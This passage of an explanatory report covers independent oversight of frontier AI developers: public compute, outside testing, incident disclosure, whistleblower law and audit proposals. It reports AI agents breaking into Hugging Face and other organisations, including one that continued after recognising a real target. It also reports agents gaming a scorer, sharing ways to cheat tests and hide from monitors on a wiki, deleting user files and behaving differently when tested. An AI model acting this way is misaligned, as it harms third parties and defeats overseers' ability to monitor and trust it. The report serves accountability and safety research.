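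Much of NAIRR's computing comes from the industry. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, and GovExec (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. A scientist who uses NAIRR to avoid depending on OpenAI could still end up relying on its help. Shared computers also don't automatically reach poorer universities. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023 the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of the users of NSF's national computing resources.

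Europe also combines public and private resources. The EU provides public supercomputers, and in October 2026 the European Commission launched RAISE, which asks companies and foundations to pledge models, computing and money for scientists. Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign up, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Donors must show support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, but they choose what to give.

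Switzerland has gone furthest towards a public model with Apertus, the fully open model described earlier. More than 10 million GPU-hours on the Alps supercomputer have gone to Apertus and related scientific models, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can also handle images and audio. According to the Swiss supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026), the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, and a Basel newsroom uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts.

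Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says it "is not about competing with frontier models". *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that after a year it had four million downloads but was still weak on some key tasks. Apertus shows that a public institution can build a useful model and publish how it did so, but researchers can't learn from it how Claude or ChatGPT works.

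### The research commons

In July 2026 Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, proposed a "research commons" that would bring together scientists from many institutions and give them frontier-scale compute, access to the best models and engineering support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Konwinski argues that fields such as aviation and medicine became safer because many people could openly look for mistakes, and that AI needs the same. He has committed $100 million of his own money to the Laude Institute, which works towards this, according to *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026).

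Konwinski concedes that a commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies, and estimates that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars in total. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, estimates that leading in open models alone would take several clusters, each with at least 10,000 H100-class chips. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a chip at roughly $30,000, so one such cluster costs about $300 million before electricity and staff.

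| Project or purchase | Cost or value |
|---|---|
| Swiss GPU-hours for Apertus and related models | about $20 million, assuming $2 an hour |
| NAIRR's operations center | $35 million over five years |
| Konwinski's commitment to Laude | $100 million |
| One cluster of 10,000 H100 chips | about $300 million |
| Training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | $340 million |
| Anthropic's data-centre rental from xAI | up to $15 billion a year |

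The Swiss total would pay for about twelve hours of Anthropic's rental.

Some people think the task is easier than this suggests. argmin's *Public Intelligence* points to Chinese models that may have cost less than $10 million to train, and argues that data is the real difficulty. The Swiss figure partly supports this. It is several times the reported cost of training DeepSeek-V3, yet Apertus is not a frontier model, so compute isn't the only thing missing. But a commons would also have to pay for the earlier research and failed experiments that DeepSeek's figure leaves out.

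How the money is divided may matter as much as the amount. The ATOM Project warns that many small projects won't produce a leading model, but public funders tend to want a fair spread across regions and universities. The 900 teams and educators NAIRR supported probably did much more varied work than one large team would have, but none could have trained a frontier model with a nine-hundredth of the total.

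A commons also wouldn't have to publish everything it makes. Konwinski rejects the idea of openness "at all costs", so the commons could let approved researchers examine a dangerous model without releasing the weights. Whoever approved the researchers would be another gatekeeper, but could publish its rules and hear appeals. The commons would also need companies to share their best models, and Konwinski doesn't explain why Anthropic or OpenAI would agree. His own companies might well benefit from cheaper open models, though that is no reason to dismiss the idea.

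### What smaller projects can still contribute

A lot of useful research doesn't need a frontier model. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that matches pictures with text. People at first credited its success mainly to its training objective, but about three years later, more careful experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. University laboratories are well suited to experiments like these, which change one thing at a time and don't have to lead to a product.

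Fully open models also let outsiders study how a model works inside, a field called interpretability. Interpretability researchers are among the heaviest users of the Olmo models, according to Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*. Olmo comes from Ai2, a non-profit institute where NSF now supports a cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips.

The main risk of studying small models is that the results won't hold for large ones. Researchers can partly check this by repeating an experiment on several models of increasing size, such as the Pythia family. If a behaviour grows steadily with size, they can reasonably expect more of it in a somewhat larger model. If it appears only in the largest, tests on the smaller models alone would have missed it, and tests on the largest model a university can afford could miss other behaviours in the same way.

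Universities and hospitals can also test finished models in settings the developer doesn't know well. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, proposes public funding for projects in which institutions pool computing power and learn from each other's data while keeping control of their own. For example, hospitals that each see too few cases of a rare complication to study it alone could together test whether a model recognises it. They would need patient records and doctors much more than 10,000 chips.

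## What can outsiders learn without the developer's permission?

Outsiders can learn a lot about how a public model behaves, but much less about what a developer does with its models internally. Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened during developers' internal tests, and the public often learned of them only because a victim noticed something or a researcher found evidence by chance.

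### Testing the public product

Anyone with an account can ask a model thousands of questions and publish the results, as researchers did with election questions before the midterms. This works best for behaviour that is common and visible in the answers.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures what an auditor loses by seeing only a model's output. The researchers trained small neural networks as auditors, let some of them see the model's inner layers as well as its output, and varied how many questions each could ask. Asking more questions helped more than seeing inside when the auditor had to estimate whether a model treats two groups differently. But inside access was decisive when the auditor had to detect a developer that passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another.

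Both tasks used small, simple models, so the results are only a rough guide to Claude or Gemini. Still, outsiders testing whether a chatbot favours men in mock job applications can probably make up for a lack of access by asking it more questions. It is harder for them to find out whether the developer is treating testers differently from other users.

Developers' rules also limit outside testing. Terms of service commonly forbid trying to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety tester may need to do. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen, who had been testing whether its image model would reproduce scenes from films, as he and Gary Marcus described in IEEE Spectrum in 2024.

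A developer's automatic filters can block legitimate work even when nobody at the developer objects to it. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

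A developer can also change a closed model without announcing it. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 test questions in May and 26 in June. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. With 1,000 questions each time, a rise from 200 refusals to 260 would happen by chance only about once in 700 tries, so it would be good evidence that something had changed, but it wouldn't show what had changed. API customers can often choose a dated version of a model, which makes a study easier to repeat, but the results may not hold for the app that most people use.

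### Safe harbour and flaw disclosure

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or loss of access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts. An independent body could vouch for researchers in advance, or the developer could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Protecting accounts probably matters more day to day, because lawsuits are rare and losing an account stops a study at once.

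A researcher and a criminal may send a model the same prompts. A company that never suspended anyone who claimed to be doing research would be easy to fool, so somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher. If the developer decides, researchers still need its permission.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), about what should happen after someone finds a flaw. They proposed a standard report form, developer programmes that accept reports of any kind of flaw (not just security holes), and a shared centre that passes reports to every company affected. The centre would help because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

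The EU's code of practice comes closest to adopting these ideas. Developers that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. But the promise is part of a scheme in which developers choose evaluators under published criteria, so it may offer little protection to an outsider with an ordinary account.

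American proposals deal more with where reports should go. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, and the House's defence bill includes a reporting programme for the Pentagon. Neither would create a general safe harbour for people who test chatbots.

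### When a victim notices

Users harmed by a model can report problems that testers would probably miss, because users give it real work and real permissions. In July 2026, users said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files and whole databases. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) lists the incident in a public register, but the entry is an AI-written summary of press coverage and doesn't independently confirm the reports. It also can't show how often the model deletes files, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar tasks went well.

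The most important case so far is the intrusion at Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous agent had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials, but it did not know whose model was responsible. Its chief executive later said the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

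OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, took these dates from the report OpenAI published in August.

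When OpenAI acknowledged its responsibility on 21 July, it wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). This looks misleading, because the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and six days after the intrusion ended. Somebody had alerted the FBI well before OpenAI noticed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026).

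Some of the details that followed came from other companies. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement (Fortune, 2026). An executive at Modal Labs, a technology company, told reporters that the agent had also hacked one of Modal's customers (Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026)). OpenAI disclosed the same day that its models had got into four accounts on four other services.

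OpenAI's full report, published on 26 August, left out the prompt given to the agents. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day, on terms OpenAI had set. They corrected OpenAI's first account, which said that the agents were looking for the answers to a test. The groups found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

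### Anthropic's disclosure

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious one, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

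Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing three incidents that no outsider seems to have known about. The two victims it had reached by the time of its announcement had not noticed anything. Anthropic also moved fairly quickly once it began looking, finding all three by 24 July and contacting the victims on 27 July. But it began only on 23 July, in response to OpenAI's disclosure.

Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because it had told Claude that the tests were simulations without internet access. That defence is reasonable for much of what happened, but one of the three models continued after recognising that its target was real. Outsiders have had to judge mostly from Anthropic's own account.

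They could hardly have found these incidents by testing Claude themselves. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and six involved a break-in. If an outsider had run 1,000 similar tests with the same failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one break-in would have been

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 4%

An outsider would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. Even that estimate is too optimistic, because one of the models was unreleased and Anthropic ran all three without the safeguards it puts on public versions. Testing a public product reveals little about how unreleased models behave in the developer's own tests.

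### What if Hugging Face had not noticed?

The public would probably have learned nothing about either company's break-ins that July. OpenAI might still have found out from its alert and felt obliged to tell Hugging Face, but it could have done so privately. Anthropic's review might have started much later, or not at all.

Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim because it already used AI to watch its systems for intruders. If the agents had attacked only companies like the ones Claude broke into, there might have been no announcement on 16 July to start the chain of events.

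OpenAI's handling of another incident is evidence that developers don't always disclose what they know. From May 2026, its agents used DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers, to share ways to cheat on tests and hide from human monitors. In late August, two outsiders, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits by searching the open web, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it on 4 September.

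OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki activity because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. This defence has some merit, since no US law required disclosure and the industry had no agreed standard. However, Representative Pat Ryan says he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, noted that the European Commission had received a report on the wiki but would not say when. Even if OpenAI told the regulator promptly, the public didn't benefit until outsiders found the pages.

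Web searches can only find what agents leave in public. In the Hugging Face case, the agents exchanged messages through OpenAI's file-sharing system, where Von Arx and Byrd could not have seen them.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within 12, but it set no timetable for complex ones (Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). The Hugging Face incident did most to prompt the framework, but OpenAI says it would have counted as complex (The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026)), so it would have had no deadline.

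Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express.

### Journalists and their sources

Reporters can find out what a company knew and when, which no one can learn by testing its model. In 2024 the New York Times revealed that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI chat room the year before. Managers had told employees but not the public, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident*.

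Readers usually can't check anonymous sources. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more widely at what the company's agents had been doing, and that others, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI called claims that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation "false". NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* includes both sides' statements. Internal emails might settle the dispute. The 15,000 wiki edits are much stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts because anyone could read them.

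### Employees who speak out

Employees often see problems first, but they can lose a lot by speaking out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns.

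Shares can discourage criticism even without such a clause. Suppose an employee receives $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and loses any unvested shares on leaving. Someone fired after one year loses $1.5 million and would have to prove retaliation, which is difficult, to have a chance of recovering it. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch a few weeks earlier. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee. She denies this, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

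Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce this risk, but they differ in whom they protect and what those people may report:

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks | A danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and shareholders, among others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
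| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US Senate bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | A "substantial and specific" danger to the public, or certain security flaws and legal violations |

California's AI law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties, and Anthropic borrowed that threshold for its leaked bill. Late amendments narrowed whom the law protects, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law protects reports to managers or the authorities, but not to newspapers.

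The EU directive is stronger in two respects. Confidentiality agreements can't take away the rights it gives, and it protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Its main gap is that it only protects employees who reasonably believe the law has been broken or is likely to be.

If an OpenAI engineer had warned a government agency in June 2026 that a planned test might let an agent attack another company, California's law would probably not have protected the engineer unless the engineer's job included dealing with risk and the possible damage was enormous. Protection under the EU directive would have depended on whether the test breached the AI Act. The Senate bill was written for warnings like this one, because it would not require the employee to identify a broken law. Its sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it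 quickly in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill.

Employees can also resign publicly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher who left Anthropic in September with a warning about existential risk drew wide attention. A resignation like that is decent evidence that someone with inside knowledge is worried. But unless the person resigning shares documents or describes specific incidents, outsiders can't tell how much of the worry comes from information that isn't public.

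### Court cases and securities filings

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents. The 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case that Anthropic later settled, described how the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books.

A court examines only the issues in a case, often years after the event, and judges let companies keep many documents confidential. A settlement can also end a case before a trial reveals more. Florida is asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. That case could reveal more about OpenAI's safety practices than a copyright case would.

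Going public forces a company to disclose information without anyone suing it. Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, US securities law has required it to publish audited accounts, regular financial reports and descriptions of its main risks, important contracts and major lawsuits. It must also disclose its largest shareholders and what it pays its top executives. Investors can sue over misleading disclosures, so these disclosures are generally more reliable than a company's blog posts. They can show who has the votes to control Anthropic and how much it depends on particular suppliers.

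Securities law mainly requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. If a company with $60 billion in revenue spends $3 million cleaning up after one of its AI agents, the cost is 0.005% of revenue, and the company could argue that investors don't need to know, even though the incident might reveal a dangerous weakness in its models. Listed companies must normally report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but that rule concerns harm to their own systems and data. It would not necessarily cover an agent that broke into someone else's.

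Google's parent company has filed these reports for more than twenty years, but outsiders still don't know how many weights its largest Gemini models have. Investors ask about revenue and costs, and the company can usually answer them without disclosing the size of its models.

A stock market listing gives employees some extra protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic employee who reasonably believed that the company had lied to investors about its safety tests could use the Act. An employee who knew something alarming that the company had never mentioned would have a much weaker claim.

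## What would an independent audit of a frontier developer involve?

An independent auditor would check a developer's safety claims against its models, its internal records and what its staff say, then publish a conclusion. This could reveal much of what outsiders now miss, such as break-ins by unreleased models during a company's own tests. No frontier developer seems to have gone through such a full audit. Outside researchers have done narrower assessments, on terms the developers largely set.

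### Audits, evaluations and product tests

Suppose a developer says that its new model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon, and that its staff confirmed this before release. Anyone with an account can test the model by asking it for help, even without the developer's permission. A firm the developer hires to evaluate the model may get access earlier and with fewer safeguards, but the developer usually decides what the firm examines. An auditor would also read the original test results, check whether they came before the release decision, and interview the people who made that decision.

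In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues say an auditor should verify the company's claims and judge its systems and practices against laws, industry practice and its own policies. The second task is harder at present because there are no agreed detailed standards for frontier AI, so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same company.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, a 2023 paper, sets out an early framework for independent audits called ASPIRE, which stands for access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. The searching attitude is easy to overlook, but an examiner with full access who only works through a checklist will miss any problem that isn't on it.

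### What each kind of access allows

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs needs just one example to show that the model can do something dangerous. Showing that it can't is much harder, because a better prompt might have worked.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can switch off its filters, retrain it and read the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Testing the model without safeguards gives a better idea of the worst it could do if they failed.

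Documents and interviews are the best evidence of how the company behaves. If managers released a model over their safety team's objections, an auditor could learn this by reading emails or interviewing staff, but not by testing the model.

Goyal and colleagues found that asking more questions helped most with measuring bias, while inside access was decisive for catching a developer that swaps its model's answers. They also varied compute, meaning the size of the neural network that served as the auditor, and ran each combination of access, number of questions and compute 64 times.

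With a reasonably large network, increasing the number of questions from 4 to 100 cut the average error in the bias estimate by 4 to 10 percentage points, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 1 to 3 points. An auditor who saw only the final answers did no better than chance at catching swapped answers, however many questions the auditor asked.

Another task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The researchers scored each auditor by how often it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the internals scored 0.90. One with 100 transcripts and a view of a single inner layer scored 0.92, and one with 3,000 transcripts and that layer scored 0.98. Using a network 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

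The auditors had trained on lies that the models were instructed to tell. On new kinds of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. A frontier model that deceived its developer would probably do so in a way the auditor had not trained on, so the high scores are not very reassuring.

The results still suggest that a developer that refuses to reveal a model's internals could instead let an auditor ask the model many more questions. That would be a good trade for a bias audit but a bad one for detecting manipulation. The study did not test documents or interviews, so it can't show how much they would help an auditor.

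### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. For a model used a million times a day, that still allows 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the trials can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million trials without a failure.

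Even the 0.1% bound holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose all 3,000 were short chats, but 5% of real uses are long agent tasks and one in ten of those fails. That makes 5,000 failures a day, five times the supposed maximum, and more short chats would never reveal them. The trials also have to be independent. If the auditor wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one 30 times, the evidence may be closer to 100 trials than to 3,000, which would raise the bound to about 3%.

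A model may also act differently when it detects a test. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo Research, a safety evaluator, found this in earlier work with OpenAI. If a model recognises 90% of the 3,000 tests and behaves well in them, the auditor can learn about normal use only from the other 300. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises to 1%, or 10,000 failures a day. In practice the problem is worse, because the auditor doesn't know which 300 tests the model failed to recognise.

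Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to generalise test results much beyond the settings of the test. Auditors could partly address this by checking real use. If a random sample of 30,000 real conversations contained no failures, the bound on the failure rate would fall to 0.01%, and the model would have no test to recognise. This check requires access to the developer's logs, protection for users' privacy, and an auditor who can recognise a failure on reading it.

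### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues is the most detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. Its authors come from more than 25 organisations. Some work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work and influence if developers adopted the plan. These authors also know better than most people what current assessments lack.

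The plan covers developers of closed models that are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting important files
- poor information security, including theft of weights
- harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

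The researchers compared this list with 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. But an incident database is a poor guide to slow or hidden harms, and the proposal deliberately leaves out broad effects on society, such as people losing skills. It also has no category for a developer's influence over voters or schools. A company could pass an audit with a chatbot that favours one political party, unless the auditor counted that as unintended behaviour.

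The proposal's best idea is to audit the whole company, because accurate findings about one model can give a misleading picture of the developer. The public chatbot may be well protected while staff use a riskier model internally. A model may pass its tests and become dangerous when someone gives it new tools, or the company may secure its API but store the model weights badly. Auditors would therefore examine the models, the computers and how the company makes decisions. For example, they would check whether the developer's records account for all its compute, since a gap could mean an undisclosed training run.

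Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, which describe how confident the auditor can be and not how safe the company is:

| Level | Length | Main access | What an auditor could find | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
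| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some internals; safety records; staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several years | All models; any system, process or decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections by several teams | Even fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

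An auditor at the first level might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An auditor at the second level might repeat the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release rules. The researchers recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible. The fourth is intended for cases such as checking an agreement between the US and China.

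To protect the developer's secrets, auditors could work at its offices on monitored computers, and only a few of them would see the most sensitive material. Merging companies already use "clean teams", whose members may read confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. The developer shouldn't see the auditors' tests, because it could train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that hides each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

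A certificate would lapse when the model, its safeguards or its use changed materially. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

The most important of the eight steps to adoption is probably creating a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies. The new body could set standards and revoke an auditor's accreditation. Other steps include accrediting auditors, giving them a safe harbour, clarifying which AI harms insurance covers, and paying for trials of the two highest levels. Governments could also require audits of the models they buy, which would give developers a commercial reason to accept audits, but only if they want government customers.

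The researchers want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public supervision. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to control all oversight of AI. But private auditors are easier for the industry to influence, so the plan depends heavily on their independence.

### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

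Financial auditing is an encouraging precedent because companies routinely let auditors read their most sensitive accounts. But auditors have also approved the accounts of companies that were committing fraud, including Enron in the US and Wirecard in Germany.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending on any one client for much of their income. Other professions typically become concerned when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Such a limit would not have helped with Enron, whose payments of about $52 million to its auditor, Arthur Andersen, in 2000 were less than 1% of Andersen's revenue. More than half of that money was for consulting, and the partners who handled Enron had much more to lose than the firm as a whole. The proposal's strict separation between auditing and consulting would have been more useful.

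Credit ratings show what can happen when companies choose who assesses them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them and could switch to an agency that was more generous. The official US inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to securities, but the final law required regulators to study the idea instead, and they never adopted it.

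There is good evidence that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make audits more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard than auditors chosen by the factories. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. An audit system for frontier developers would copy most of this design if the developers paid into a common fund and an independent body chose the auditors.

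Frontier developers still choose their own evaluators. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without relying directly on the company being audited. Ending payment by developers would not be enough to make evaluators independent, because they would still need developers to give them access. METR, for example, takes no fees from developers but can't study their unreleased models without an invitation.

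METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack shows how this dependence can affect what the public reads. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues. They changed the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had shaped their judgement calls. That disclosure was honest, but readers can't know how a less cautious report would have differed.

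Control over publication is the most contested issue. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Unnamed sources told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. This rule gives the most freedom to the evaluators Anthropic knows best. Financial regulators worry about such long relationships between auditors and clients, and US rules make lead audit partners rotate every five years.

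*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

### What outside assessors do now

Government institutes test models before or after release under voluntary agreements. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Its experts combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks AI agents, and the resulting attack took control in about half of attempts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The discovery was valuable, but the public account comes from the company that CAISI tested.

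Because the agreements are voluntary, developers can decline. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not submit its latest model to the UK institute in September 2026. Governments can also keep results secret. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites press reports that Trump administration officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models. CAISI may still find and fix serious flaws, but without public reports, voters can't tell whether it does.

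Private assessors now get deeper access. In late September, leading developers pledged at the White House to work with independent evaluators, and on 16 November OpenAI announced four "embedded" assessors who would work inside the company:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
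- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for success at tasks), and plans a separate test of its monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

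In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the actual terms give them much less. Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information on grounds such as security or trade secrets. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

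Some of Apollo's terms are better than critics suggest. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it can confirm it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily, but judged that the arrangement broke Altman's promise. Both points seem right. The assessors get some of the internals included in the proposal's second level, but they examine only parts of the company.

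### METR's review of Anthropic

The best published example so far is METR's report of 5 November 2026 on how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR worked on it for 11 weeks, during which it interviewed staff and had access to internal data on training, compute and unreleased models.

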